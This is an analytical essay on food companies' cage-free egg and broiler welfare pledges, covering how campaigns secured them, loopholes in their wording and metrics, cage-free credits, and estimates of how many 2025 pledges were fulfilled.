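# Cage-free and broiler welfare pledges after the campaign: who kept them, how they were enforced, and what the record suggests for AI safety pledges

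## How food companies came to make the pledges

Cage-free and broiler welfare pledges are public promises by food companies to buy eggs or chicken only from farms that meet a stated animal welfare standard. Animal-welfare groups won most of them between about 2015 and 2019, some through private negotiation and others through public campaigns. Well over a thousand companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A smaller number signed the Better Chicken Commitment (BCC), a set of standards for chickens raised for meat. Most of the pledges had deadlines in 2025 or 2026, so there is now a record of what many companies did when a voluntary promise came due. Developers of advanced AI have since made voluntary safety pledges, which can be compared with this record.

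### Hens, broilers and cages

Laying hens and broilers (chickens raised for meat) have different welfare problems. A laying hen may spend more than a year in the same housing, while a broiler, bred for fast growth, usually goes to slaughter at four to six weeks. Broilers in the US and Europe mostly live loose on the floor of large sheds, so campaigners object to the crowding, the bare surroundings and the rapid growth rather than to cages. The rapid growth often damages the birds' legs and hearts.

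For laying hens, the argument is about housing. A battery cage is a small, bare wire cage for several birds. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* gives a typical group as five to nine hens with 412 to 438 square centimetres each, or roughly 70% of a sheet of US letter paper. Enriched cages are larger, and *Maternal age and maternal environment affect stress reactivity* describes them as holding 15 to 100 birds, with nests, low perches and foraging mats. EU law bans battery cages but allows enriched cages at 750 square centimetres per hen. Enriched cages do not satisfy a cage-free pledge. In cage-free housing, hundreds or thousands of hens move about a barn or an aviary, which is a barn with platforms at several levels. Strom (2015) pointed out in *McDonald's Plans a Shift to Eggs From Only Cage-Free Hens* that "cage-free" does not imply access to the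 outdoors.

Cages spread because they are cheap to run. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) traces them to Milton Arndt, a Pennsylvania metalworker who in 1931 put 220 birds outdoors and 220 in indoor cages. The caged birds ate less and laid more. Going back to cage-free housing is expensive. United Egg Producers, the trade body for most US egg farmers, put its cost at about $45 a bird, compared with about $15 for conventional cages (*Egg producers between rock and hard place on cage-free egg production*, FoodNavigator-USA, 2017).

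The trade body also disputed that hens gain from the change. *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement* (Brulliard, 2016) reports that a 2015 study with food-industry backing found more deaths and worse air in aviaries than in colony cages, which are roomier than conventional cages. Campaigners replied that the farmers running those aviaries had no experience of them, and cited European research with better results. The Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates how long animals spend in pain, has since calculated that the change cuts what it calls disabling pain by 64%. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the campaigns, cites this figure in their favour.

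### Buyers and producers

The companies that made the pledges (grocers, restaurants, hotels, caterers and food manufacturers) generally own no hens. They buy eggs from producers, who own the birds and barns and have to build the new housing. When McDonald's (2015) announced that it would go cage-free in the US and Canada, its US business was buying about two billion eggs a year, of which about 13 million, or less than 1%, were cage-free. McDonald's relied on its suppliers to convert, and the first large one was Herbruck's Poultry Ranch in Michigan. Strom reported that Herbruck's was already changing its barns to comply with a 2009 state law.

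Supply contracts link egg producers to their customers. For *The Transition to Cage-Free Eggs* (2023), a study with funding from egg and grocery trade groups, Caputo, Lusk and colleagues interviewed seven US egg producers in June 2022. All seven sold most of their eggs to a few main customers under formal contracts, some of them decades old, and said the customer drives the decision to go cage-free.

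Campaigners targeted the buyers because they are few and large. Fortune (2015) reported that the average American was expected to eat about 258 eggs that year, while the caterer Aramark would buy 230 million. A company's policy also applies across state and national borders, so production cannot simply move to a place with weaker rules. Buyers had also been getting bigger. *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), puts the market share of the four largest US food retailers at 13% in 1990 and 33% later. Large consumer brands also have more to lose from bad publicity than an egg farm that few shoppers could name.

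### The course of a campaign

A typical campaign began with an advocacy group privately asking a food company for a meeting, often with someone the group had known for years. The group requested a policy of buying only cage-free eggs by a stated year, and it might offer to help with the transition. If the company hesitated, the group described the campaign it would run against the company. Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* notes that many companies committed once they had seen the campaign plan.

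Aaron Ross of The Humane League, a US group, told Open Philanthropy that the overwhelming majority of commitments came through negotiation. The French retailer Carrefour is a well-documented example. In September 2016 Ross met its executives near Paris and told them that if they refused to make a pledge, a coalition of groups would send protesters in chicken costumes to its headquarters and stores, buy advertisements and try to tie the brand to animal cruelty. The meeting ended without agreement because the two sides could not settle on a deadline. A few months later, without a public campaign, Carrefour agreed to go fully cage-free in France, and the other leading French retailers soon did the same.

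Costco, the US warehouse chain, promised in 2007 to go cage-free but set no date, and by 2015 it would not discuss the matter with the Humane Society of the United States (now Humane World for Animals). *A Decade of Progress toward Ending the Intensive Confinement of Farm Animals*, a paper by the society's own staff, describes the public campaign that followed. The society released undercover video from a Pennsylvania supplier whose caged hens laid eggs sold in cartons with pictures of birds at pasture. It complained about the pictures to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, and filed a shareholder proposal. In other difficult campaigns, groups also organised street protests, bought advertising around company headquarters and recruited film actors to write letters. Costco pledged again in 2015. Campaigners cared so much about dates because nobody could say when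 an undated promise, like Costco's first, had been broken.

The campaign ended when the company announced its pledge. The group stopped protesting and thanked the company publicly, sometimes in a joint press release. Advocates also placed advertisements praising new policies in grocery and restaurant trade magazines, which rewarded the company and showed competitors that they were falling behind. The group then took the pledge to the next company in the same sector.

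### The wave of 2015 to 2018

A few years earlier, the groups had sought a more modest change. In 2011 the Humane Society made a deal with United Egg Producers to seek a federal law that would move the whole industry to enriched cages. The pork and beef industries feared the precedent and lobbied against the bill. Congress declined to pass it, and the deal collapsed in 2014. Most of the large farm-animal groups then agreed, for the first time, to press companies on a single issue.

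The campaigners worked sector by sector, starting with the caterers. Aramark and Sodexo pledged in early 2015, and McDonald's followed in September. Target announced its pledge in January 2016 and was among the first big retailers to commit, according to Fortune (2016), which also reported a Humane Society campaigner's view that McDonald's had started a landslide. Walmart, Kroger and Albertsons pledged within months. By August 2016, Brulliard reported, nearly 200 US companies that together bought half of the country's eggs had pledged.

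The Humane League, Mercy For Animals, the Humane Society and Compassion in World Farming won most of the American pledges. Bollard (2019), in *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?*, counted more than 300 from US companies between 2015 and 2017, won by fewer than 50 full-time advocates, and over 800 from companies elsewhere. The Humane League founded the Open Wing Alliance in 2016 to coordinate groups abroad, so that a multinational could face protests in several countries at once. In Britain, some of the pressure came from outside the professional groups. Lucy Gavaghan, a 14-year-old, started a petition that collected over 280,000 signatures, and South West Farmer credits it with leading the major supermarkets to promise cage-free eggs by 2025. Worldwide counts vary. Bollard and Buckland reported over 2,700 companies in June 2025, and Coefficient Giving, where Bollard works, reported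 over 3,400 two months later.

Open Philanthropy paid for much of this campaigning. It granted $3 million to the four American campaigns from early 2016 and a further $3.8 million to seven groups for work abroad. But the McDonald's pledge came before any of that money, and Open Philanthropy conceded that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable by then.

The campaigns' role in causing the pledges is harder to establish than either side suggests. McDonald's attributed its decision to its customers' expectations, but cage-free eggs were then less than a tenth of the market, and many pledges came straight after a campaign against the company concerned. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence by a research group that serves animal advocates, finds this pattern persuasive but notes that it rests on case studies, since nobody keeps a full database of which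 companies the groups approached, when and how. The egg industry also credited the campaigners, though it had no incentive to do so. The Poultry Site's *Farming in focus* (2019) attributed the announcements to years of activist pressure. *Egg producer attitudes and expectations regarding the transition to cage-free production*, the journal version of part of the Caputo study, adds two other motives, protecting the brand and coping with differing state rules. It seems that most companies pledged to satisfy campaigners, and that few did so because shoppers had stopped buying caged eggs.

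### Why so many pledges said 2025

The 2025 deadline came largely from McDonald's. On 9 September 2015 the company said it would switch to cage-free eggs over ten years. It bought more than 4% of the country's eggs, and fewer than 10% of American hens were cage-free, so it could not find enough cage-free eggs quickly. Earlier pledges had used other dates, such as Burger King's 2017, but after McDonald's, 2025 became the usual deadline. Nearly 200 companies followed its lead within a year, according to Kowitt's *Five Things You Didn't Know About McDonald's and Cage-Free Eggs* (2016). Chad Gregory, the head of United Egg Producers, told Agri-Pulse in 2019 that the big buyers "all went on that list" in 2015 and 2016. More than 1,000 pledges worldwide, about 40% of the total, had a 2025 deadline. Faunalytics observes that companies often set their dates in response to campaign pressure or adopted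 a benchmark year without working out a realistic timeline.

Campaigners deny that they forced an impossible date on companies. The Humane League's *The 2025 Eggsposé* (2025) stresses that companies set all the deadlines themselves and that most had ten years. Bollard and Buckland likewise recall companies insisting that they needed a long time. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since campaigners demanded a date, companies preferred a distant one, and a well-known competitor had already set one.

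Ten years was probably enough for any single company to switch to cage-free eggs. The leading US restaurant and convenience chains that did so took 6.57 years on average, according to Humane League figures cited by Faunalytics, though that average excludes the chains that failed. Meeting all the pledges together was harder. In 2017, United Egg Producers calculated that the pledges of 219 companies would require 224 million cage-free hens by 2025. The US had about 26 million at the time of the estimate, not counting those on organic farms, and the group put the cost of closing the gap at $9 billion. As a trade group, it had an interest in making the task look large, but the pledges did require more hens, and companies had been able to announce them without working out where the hens would come from.

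### The compliance gap

The compliance gap is the difference between what companies pledged to do by a date and what they had done by then. For a single company, the gap is the shortfall in percentage points, so a grocer that promised 100% cage-free eggs and reached 30% has a gap of 70 points. For a cohort, meaning all the pledges that share a deadline year, the gap is the share of pledges that companies have not fulfilled. The two measures can differ because a chain that promised 100% and reached 95% still has an unfulfilled pledge. As of February 2026, companies had not fulfilled about a third of all cage-free pledges due by the end of 2025.

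The gap arose in the years between announcement and deadline. An announcement costs a buyer very little and ends the protests at once, while the expense comes later and falls first on the producer. Caputo and colleagues' interviewees said that a new cage-free facility takes two to three years to build, not counting permit delays, and that banks want a long-term contract before they lend. None of the seven would build on pledges they regarded as voluntary and informal. One described retailers who promised to buy cage-free eggs in 2025 but could not say who would buy them in 2023 and 2024, while the new barns were coming into use. A retailer that moved early risked losing customers to a competitor still selling cheaper caged eggs, so retailers and producers each waited for the other to act.

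As early as April 2017, Gregory told FoodNavigator-USA that farmers had basically stopped building cage-free barns because there was already a surplus of the eggs. Hellmann's, the mayonnaise brand, was an exception. According to the same article, it had given its suppliers multi-year contracts and finished three years ahead of schedule. Mayonnaise is an easier case than supermarket eggs, where shoppers see caged and cage-free prices side by side, but the contracts gave suppliers a reason to build that a press release did not. In Britain, The Grocer quoted an egg-industry consultant who blamed the delay there on a lack of retailer commitments in producers' contracts. BakeryAndSnacks' *UK companies must crack on with cage-free egg pledges* (2025) reported that many companies had neither invested early nor engaged their suppliers.

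By August 2016, when the Washington Post ran Brulliard's article about the movement's "victory", campaign groups were already turning to other countries and to broilers. Most of the pledges would not fall due for more than nine years. A Humane League leader had warned Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal groups for donors, that such long-term changes are hard to enforce "without much teeth". The leader gave the example of a European grocer that won an award for a commitment and went back on it a few years later. Some groups dispute that they moved on. Humane World for Animals says it does not walk away once it has a commitment, and points to its work connecting companies with cage-free farmers and training producers.

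But even a group that stayed had lost most of its leverage. A company with a 2025 deadline and no interim targets could do nothing until 2024 without breaking its pledge, and it is hard to organise a protest against a company that hasn't yet broken its pledge. Bollard saw this problem in 2019 and urged companies to set earlier milestones. He cited as a good example the grocery group Ahold Delhaize, where four of the American chains were to be cage-free by the end of 2022 and the other two by 2025. In December 2024, Ahold Delhaize postponed its deadline by seven years.

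## What the pledges said, and the escape clauses in them

Most cage-free pledges were a sentence or two in a press release or purchasing policy, and two companies that both promised to be cage-free by 2025 could have committed to quite different things. A full pledge specifies which housing counts as cage-free, which eggs and parts of the business it covers, and its deadline. It also specifies how the company will measure progress, how often it must report, and what would excuse a failure to meet the pledge. According to *Cage-Free Is the New Standard*, The Humane League's guide for food companies, campaigners want pledges to cover all of a company's eggs, set a clear deadline, exclude enriched cages and require a progress report at least once a year.

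The Spanish hotel group RIU came close to this model. In an announcement from Humane Society International, RIU promised that by the end of 2025 every egg eaten "in all our hotels and in all our products" would be cage-free. It also promised to report publicly every year, and it refused eggs from combination systems. Compassion in World Farming's *Cage-Free Award general criteria* define these as compact multi-tier housing in which a farmer can close the doors and shut hens permanently inside one tier. Because closing the doors turns a cage-free barn into a caged one, a pledge that mentions only "cage-free eggs" leaves room for argument about whether these systems count.

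### Which eggs, and whose

Food companies buy shell eggs, which are whole; liquid eggs, which come already broken for use in large kitchens; and ingredient eggs, which are inside products such as cakes and mayonnaise. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* notes that liquid and processed eggs are harder to find cage-free than shell eggs in most markets. A pledge that omits them can therefore omit the hardest part. Marriott's sustainability chief, Naguib (2018), in *Decision Maker Response*, promised "100% cage-free eggs (shell and liquid)", which leaves out the egg in bought-in pastries. Choice Hotels' *Cage-Free Eggs* uses the broader phrase "shell, liquid and egg products".

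The frozen-food maker CJ Schwan's limited its cage-free pledge to products that are more than 5% egg by weight. Its *Delivering on our cage-free egg commitment* (2026) reports that the company met the pledge, and credits "recipe reformulation" as well as new sourcing. A product that goes from 6% egg to 4% is no longer covered by the pledge, even if its eggs come from caged hens.

In March 2017 the caterer Aramark extended its 100% cage-free commitment worldwide, with a 2025 deadline, "including liquid and shell eggs" (Aramark, 2017), but its policy documents exclude some eggs. Unless a pledge states otherwise, Aramark's *Sustainable Sourcing Policy* (2021) restricts dated pledges to "controlled spend", which it defines as including "contracted products from authorized suppliers". Eggs that a kitchen buys outside those contracts would not normally count. A footnote, which Aramark's *Global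 Sustainable Sourcing Policy* (2024) keeps, also excludes "egg as an ingredient such as the eggs in a prebaked or prepackaged product". Aramark's definition of processed eggs covers pre-scrambled egg but not the egg in a ready-made muffin. The 100% therefore applies to a smaller total, which only Aramark can calculate.

Some limits on what a pledge covers are reasonable. A wholesaler does not write the recipe for another company's branded cake, and Compassion in World Farming's award criteria require retailers to cover ingredient eggs only in own-label products. *Policies Roadmap* (2025), from the British wholesaler Bidfood, makes the same distinction. For shell eggs, the award covers both own-label and branded cartons, but some companies have claimed success while covering less. In a joint statement that Compassion in World Farming published, a group of companies confirmed that "all our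 shell eggs and/or all our egg products" were cage-free in Europe. Under that wording, a company could still buy caged eggs in one of the two forms. A footnote limits the French retailer Auchan's claim to its own-brand shell eggs. Other pledges were so unclear that Compassion in World Farming, in the 2019 edition of EggTrack, its yearly review of company progress, could not tell which eggs, countries or brands they covered.

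Hotel chains have a further difficulty because most of their hotels belong to franchisees, who pay to use the brand and run their own kitchens. Marriott's 2018 pledge covered "all owned, managed and franchised properties". Choice Hotels instead committed to provide its hotels "with suppliers of cage-free eggs", aiming to reach 100% by 2025. Choice could give every franchisee a list of cage-free farms and argue that it had kept its promise, even if none of them changed what they bought.

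### What the percentage counts

Companies measure progress by eggs, spending, sales or sites, and the choice can change the result a great deal. For example, a chain might have nine small hotels that buy 1,000 eggs each and one resort that buys 9,000. If the small hotels go cage-free and the resort does not, 90% of the chain's sites are cage-free but only 50% of its eggs are. If cage-free eggs cost 1.5 times as much as caged ones, they make up 60% of its egg spending.

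Four Seasons counted the share of its hotels that use only cage-free eggs. Marriott reports the share of egg spending that goes to cage-free eggs, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a release from animal groups in Asia that compares ten companies' pledges with their results. Both measures at least depend on what the hotels bought, but neither gives the number of eggs.

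IHG, the group behind Holiday Inn, uses a looser measure. IHG's *2025 ESG Databook* counts a hotel as cage-free if it belongs to a brand for which IHG has introduced a cage-free standard, operates in a market with cage-free regulations, or serves no liquid or whole eggs. Meeting the first criterion is only weak evidence that a hotel's kitchen follows the standard. In Canada, the share of hotels that IHG counts as cage-free rose from 7.6% to 73.6% in the year IHG introduced the standard there.

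IHG counts hotels that serve no eggs as compliant. This is accurate, since they buy no caged eggs, but it raises the percentage without any change in purchasing. Suppose that 40 of 100 hotels serve no eggs and that 30 of the other 60 have switched. IHG's method gives 70%, although only half of the hotels that serve eggs have switched. IHG publishes one combined figure, so an outsider cannot separate the two groups. IHG owns or leases only 17 of its nearly 7,000 hotels, and a brand standard is probably its best means of influencing the rest. But the percentage does not measure progress toward the 2016 goal, which was "to source only cage-free eggs" everywhere.

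The US arm of the caterer Compass Group has a different problem because it keeps taking on new clients. Compass Group (2026) reported that 86% of its eggs were cage-free, and 100% in accounts it had managed for more than a year. New accounts arrive with their old suppliers, so some allowance for them seems fair. But only 58% of the company's shell eggs were cage-free. If the older accounts bought no caged eggs, the newer ones must have bought at least 42% of all the shell eggs, which seems like a lot.

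### Promises and aims

In its original announcement, IHG (2016) said it had worked with The Humane League "to commit to sourcing 100% cage-free eggs" in the US, Canada and Europe no later than 2022. For the rest of the world, it had only "an overall goal" for 2025. A company that misses a goal can say it tried, without having broken its word. Bidfood's pledge is weaker still. The company is "committed to the move towards cage-free eggs by the end of 2025", and almost any increase in cage-free eggs would count as a move towards them.

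Aramark's policies show that a hedge can appear well away from the promise it qualifies. The 2024 policy states, "We are committed to sourcing 100% cage-free eggs", but a footnote to the section heading describes the dates as those by which "we aim to fully meet our commitments". For broilers, Aramark "will require" its European suppliers to meet the standards by 2026, but in the US and Canada it is "asking our supply chain" to act, a pledge it could keep just by asking. The wording can also soften after a deadline. In 2021 Aramark's policy on pork was that it "will purchase only 100% group-housed pork by the end of 2022". By 2024 Aramark stated that it "intended to" do so.

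Some deadlines were ambiguous. "By 2025", which Walmart and Choice Hotels used, could mean the start or the end of the year, whereas RIU, Marriott and Bidfood specified the end. A deadline also leaves open whether the company must stay cage-free afterwards. Aramark pledged to buy only cage-free shell, liquid and processed eggs in the US by the end of 2020, and reported that it had completed the shell-egg part in 2015. Its 2024 policy repeats the US pledge without a date. Aramark's *Responsible Sourcing Progress and Priorities* (2026) reports that 54% of its US shell eggs were cage-free, a result the company attributes partly to bird flu.

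Other companies have replaced or removed their pledges. Under its September 2026 policy, Kraft Heinz promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, Media OutReach Newswire reported. Elsewhere the company will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability of cage-free eggs". Inspire Brands, which owns Dunkin' and Arby's, no longer states its worldwide goal on its website. Comparing a company's current policy with its results may therefore show no shortfall, because the company has removed the promise it missed.

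### Walmart's conditions

Walmart's pledge was the most important because the company had about a quarter of the US grocery market. On 5 April 2016, Walmart (2016) announced a "goal to transition to a 100 percent cage-free egg supply chain by 2025". A list of highlights further down the release repeated the goal with three conditions: "based on available supply, affordability and customer demand". The release also used the word "commitment" several times, including in its subheading.

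Coverage of Walmart's pledge differed on how firm it was. Compassion in World Farming's *CIWF Applauds Walmart's commitment to 100% cage-free eggs* (2016) treats it as a promise, as did Fortune (2016), which reported that Walmart was "committing to fully source cage-free eggs". Reuters' *Wal-Mart to switch to cage-free egg supply chain by 2025* (2016) uses the more cautious phrase "aiming to phase out". The poultry trade site WATTAgNet noticed the conditions at once, calling the one about supply "now usual" and pointing out that Walmart had added affordability and demand.

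Walmart did not specify how many eggs would be enough, what price would be affordable or how it would measure demand. It also has some control over all three conditions. It sets its shelf prices and chooses which cartons to stock, and firm orders from a buyer that large would encourage farmers to build cage-free barns. If Walmart sells caged eggs for less on the same shelf and shoppers choose them, it can cite their choice as a lack of demand for cage-free eggs.

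Walmart had reason to be cautious in 2016, since nobody could know what eggs would cost nine years later. But it could have named a price above which the goal would lapse, which would have protected the company and let others check whether the goal still applied.

Walmart later changed the wording again. The version of its *Animal Welfare* page with figures for the 2023 financial year restates the 2016 goal as "subject to regulatory changes", a condition absent from the original release. The 2026 version calls the goal a "2025 aspiration" for shell eggs and acknowledges that Walmart did not achieve it. Cage-free eggs made up 30.4% of shell-egg sales at its US stores. The same page reports that 100% of Walmart's suppliers comply with its general welfare standards for shell eggs, so those standards must allow cages.

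### Cage-free credits

In parts of Asia, food companies may struggle to buy cage-free eggs because few farms produce them, and small volumes are expensive to transport and keep separate from caged eggs. Global Food Partners, a consultancy that works on cage-free supply in Asia, launched a credit system in 2020 to address this problem.

A farm that meets an approved cage-free standard receives certificates for the eggs it produces. It sells the eggs on the ordinary market, at the price of caged eggs, and sells the certificates separately to a food company. The company keeps buying caged eggs from its usual supplier and sets the certificates against them. As The Poultry Site's *Global Food Partners teams up with Impact Alliance* (2020) explains, the buyer receives no physical cage-free eggs. One credit covers about 1,000 eggs, to judge from Protein Report's *Compass Group India backs cage-free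 egg transition with credits and training center*, where about 4,000 credits offset four million. A company may buy credits only from countries where it could eventually source the eggs themselves, according to Eco-Business' *Can offsets help resolve a chicken-and-egg problem with cage-free eggs?*

The Humane League's *What Are Cage-Free Impact Incentives* gives a worked example with invented prices. A company needs a million eggs but can find only 500,000 cage-free ones, at $1.50 each. It buys those and 500,000 caged eggs at $1 each, then pays another farm $0.50 an egg to cover the extra cost of producing 500,000 cage-free eggs for other customers. The company spends $1.5 million in total, the same as a million cage-free eggs would have cost, and as many hens live outside cages as if it had bought a million cage-free eggs itself.

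Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops and restaurants in airports and railway stations, was the first company to report meeting a worldwide pledge partly through credits. Its *Animal Welfare Commitments* (2026) lists cage-free purchases in Asia as 0% in 2024 and 100% in 2025, and notes that the 2025 figure combines 62% physical eggs and 38% credits. The Open Wing Alliance counted the pledge as fulfilled, and The Humane League called it a major global victory.

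Compassion in World Farming's *Position Note* (2024) accepts credits where cage-free eggs are not available at scale, but only as a temporary measure, and companies must switch to physical eggs within three years. Until then, they must report the percentages covered by credits and by physical eggs separately, and must not announce that they are 100% cage-free or have met their commitment. The group also worries that credits could slow the growth of physical supply, since a company that can buy them has less reason to press its own suppliers to change.

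The Humane League argues that credit payments create cage-free eggs that would not otherwise exist, and that this distinguishes credits from carbon offsets. But it also says the payments go to farmers whose cage-free eggs "would otherwise be sold into the general market" without a premium, and those eggs already exist. Paying for them may keep a farm in business or help it expand, but it doesn't take another hen out of a cage for every egg offset.

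Lagardère pledged in 2018 not to distribute "any product containing egg or egg product" from caged hens in any of its restaurants or shops, according to AviationPros' *Paradies Lagardère Commits Not to Use Any Cage Egg by 2025* (2018). Even a credit that works perfectly does not meet that pledge. The 2026 figures cover only eggs bought for the company's own dining brands, and in Asia credits made up over a third of that total. Lagardère disclosed the split, and it may well have done as much for hens as physical purchases would have. But its statement that its dining operations were "purchasing only eggs from cage-free hens" was not accurate for Asia.

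### Could an outsider tell?

Humane World for Animals' *Cage-Free Implementation Guide* (2025) advises companies to make a commitment "specific, time bound and measurable". A stricter test is whether someone outside the company could tell, on the deadline, if it had kept its pledge. That requires a pledge that defines failure in advance and a published figure that measures what the company promised.

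Bidfood's pledge fails on the wording, because "the move towards" has no end point. Walmart's published figure is clear, and it missed its target by a wide margin, but nobody can show that it broke its pledge while the conditions remain undefined. IHG's goal is plain enough, but its percentage measures something else. Lagardère published enough for readers to judge the credits for themselves, but not the packaged food in its shops.

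The wording of RIU's pledge passes, but an outsider would still have to get the result from RIU, because only the company and its suppliers can see which eggs the hotels bought.

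## How many cage-free pledges were met

The Open Wing Alliance calculated that, as of July 2025, companies worldwide had met 92% of the cage-free pledges due in 2024 or earlier. Sarfas (2025) wrote in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that this record "bodes well for caged hens". Seven months later, Faunalytics put the share at 64% for pledges due in 2025 or earlier. The share fell because the second figure includes pledges due in 2025. More pledges were due that year than in any other, and companies had met a much smaller share of them. Both figures come from Chicken Watch, a public database of pledges, so the drop is not the result of a stricter tracker.

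### The 2025 cohort

Neither figure gives the result for the 2025 pledges alone, but it is possible to work it out roughly. Let E be the number of pledges due in 2024 or earlier, N the number due in 2025, and r the share of the 2025 pledges that companies had fulfilled. In February 2026 the rate was 93% for the earlier deadlines and 64% for everything together, so:

0.64 × (E + N) = 0.93 × E + r × N

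Companies had met an estimated 25% to 31% of the pledges due in 2025, depending on how many earlier pledges there were. If there were 1,150 earlier pledges and 1,000 due in 2025, the overall rate of 64% means companies had met 1,376 pledges. They had met 93% of the earlier ones, or about 1,070, which leaves 306 of the 1,000 due in 2025, or 31%. With 1,350 earlier pledges, the same calculation gives 25%.

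The result depends mostly on the relative sizes of the two groups, and the Alliance's statements about those conflict. In 2024 it counted 2,599 pledges and said that almost 40% of them, a little over 1,000, had a 2025 deadline. But in its 2025 release, carried in Ethical Marketing News' *New Report*, it said that more pledges were due at the end of 2025 than in all previous years combined. If so, N is larger than E and the rate for the 2025 cohort was at least 35%.

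| Pledges due in 2024 or earlier | Pledges due in 2025 | Implied share of 2025 pledges fulfilled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,350 | 1,000 | 25% |
| 1,150 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 1,150 | 1,150 | 35% |
| 1,150 | 1,600 | 43% |

The last row is an extreme case. It assumes that all of the roughly 2,750 pledging companies the Alliance counted in mid-2025 had a 2025 deadline unless they had an earlier one, although some had chosen later years. The calculation also assumes that the 93% applies to all the earlier pledges. The Alliance's 92% from the previous July suggests that this is roughly right, and using 92% instead raises the results by only about a point. It seems safe to say that companies had met fewer than half of the 2025 pledges by early February 2026, and probably about three in ten.

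The earlier record was therefore a poor guide to the 2025 deadline. In its *Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022), the Open Wing Alliance had expected companies to fulfil every pledge due by 2025 on time. One likely reason they didn't is that companies chose their own deadlines, and those that could switch easily had little reason to choose a distant one. Viking Cruises, for example, reached 99% cage-free eggs a year after publishing its pledge. The companies that asked for ten years probably included many that needed to find a lot of eggs or did not much want to switch.

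Campaign groups kept using the 92% figure after it was no longer a good measure of pledges overall. The Humane League's *Fair and Fowl 2025*, published in October 2025, cites it as evidence of "significant global progress in 2025". BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), which restates a Humane League release, still listed it among the key data in May 2026. The figure is accurate for the deadlines it covers, but by then it left out more than 1,000 other pledges that had also fallen due.

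### Late reports and later counts

Some of the shortfall was probably due to delayed reporting. The 64% figure dates from 2 February 2026, barely a month after the deadline, and many companies publish a year's results in the following spring or summer. Later in February, for example, the Open Wing Alliance (2026) announced that Lagardère Travel Retail had fulfilled its pledge, partly with credits.

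Fulfillment rates for earlier pledges also rose after their deadlines. As of April 2024, the rate for the 1,342 pledges due by 2023 was 89%, with 143 outstanding. About a year later it had reached 93%, according to a member of the Alliance's team in the online discussion *89% of cage-free egg commitments*. Companies had therefore fulfilled, or belatedly reported fulfilling, about 50 more pledges, roughly a third of those outstanding. If companies with 2025 deadlines catch up at the same pace, they will have fulfilled about half of the pledges due that year by early 2027.

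That may be too hopeful, because several large companies have stopped trying to meet their original pledge. The caterer Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in countries where cage-free supply is still developing, and Unilever has said it will end its commitment to reach 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. In November 2026, Media OutReach Newswire listed ten multinationals that had promised to be cage-free worldwide by 2025 and found that none had confirmed doing so in Asia. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) found that most businesses that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 had not delivered them.

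Another 2026 count uses a different list of companies. The Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare, which the campaign groups Compassion in World Farming and Four Paws support, ranks large food companies each year. Its 2026 edition assessed 149 companies, of which 139 have eggs in their supply chains. Food and Drink Technology's *BBFAW* reports that 69% of the 139 had targets to eliminate cages for hens, which is 96 companies. New Food Magazine reports that only 18% had a fully cage-free supply chain. That is 25 companies if the percentage refers to all 139, or 17 if it refers to the 96 with targets, so the number that had finished was between 18% and 26% of the number with targets.

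This is close to the estimate for the 2025 cohort, though the two figures measure slightly different things. The benchmark covers very large companies, many of which operate in dozens of countries, and some of their targets have later deadlines. Results can be much better in narrower groups. The Humane League (2026) found that most of the US food and drink manufacturers it evaluated had followed through.

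### Why the totals do not add up

Readers should be able to follow each cohort through the Alliance's yearly reports, but the percentages are based on inconsistent numbers. The table lists the figures from the reports and their press releases.

| Date of figures | Deadlines covered | Share fulfilled | Numbers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | 2020 or earlier | 85% | – |
| April 2022 | 2021 or earlier | 88% | 982, given both as pledges due and as pledges fulfilled |
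| May 2023 | 2022 or earlier | 89% | 1,157 fulfilled |
| April 2024 | 2023 or earlier | 89% | 1,342 due, 1,199 fulfilled |
| July 2025 | 2024 or earlier | 92% | "a total of 1,147 food companies" |

The number of pledges due fell from 1,342 to 1,147. It should only rise, because each row covers all the pledges in the row above plus another year's. The 2025 total is also smaller than the number of companies that the Open Wing Alliance (2023) had reported as already cage-free two years earlier.

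Part of the trouble is careless press releases. The 2022 release, reproduced in Ethical Marketing News as *88% of corporate cage-free commitments have been fulfilled*, gives 982 as both the number of companies that had completed the transition and the number of pledges that had fallen due. Both cannot be right if the rate was 88%. The release's sector figures for completed transitions add up to 981. The full report explains that some pledges belong to more than one sector, so that total should be at least the number fulfilled, which therefore can't have been 982. So 982 was the number due, and companies had fulfilled about 864. The 1,157 in the 2023 release may be the same mistake, since 982, 1,157 and 1,342 would make a plausible series for pledges due.

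The 2024 release has a different error. Wisner (2024), in *New Data Shows 89% Of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled*, gives 1,199 completed transitions, but the breakdown by sector is identical to the one from 2022, evidently because someone copied the old list. The release's main figures are consistent with each other, since 1,199 is 89% of 1,342. The Humane League's *At 89%, the cage-free policy fulfillment rate is still holding strong* gives 1,201 for the same count, a trivial difference.

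None of this accounts for the fall to 1,147. The 2025 release may have given the number fulfilled as the total, the reverse of the 2022 mistake. In that case about 1,247 pledges would have been due, still nearly 100 fewer than the year before. The Alliance may instead have begun to count companies rather than pledges, since a multinational may have made separate pledges for several regions. It may also have removed companies that had closed or merged.

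The total probably fell because the Alliance changed how it counted pledges, not because it removed failed ones to improve its rate. Most of the missing entries were fulfilled pledges. If 1,147 was the total and the rate was 92%, companies had fulfilled about 1,055 pledges, roughly 145 fewer than in the previous report, while the number outstanding fell from 143 to about 92. The Alliance did not explain the change in its release, so the percentages in these reports are more reliable than the totals.

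### What the rate leaves out

Chicken Watch puts each pledge into one of three groups. A pledge is "fulfilled" if the company is fully cage-free, "reporting" if it has published partial progress and "not reporting" if it has published nothing. Trackers normally rely on the company's own statement, which they have limited means of checking. Some companies listed as "not reporting" may have met their pledges, since a small restaurant chain could switch to cage-free eggs and never announce it. Of the pledges due by 2023, 7% were "not reporting" at the 2024 count and 2% were "reporting".
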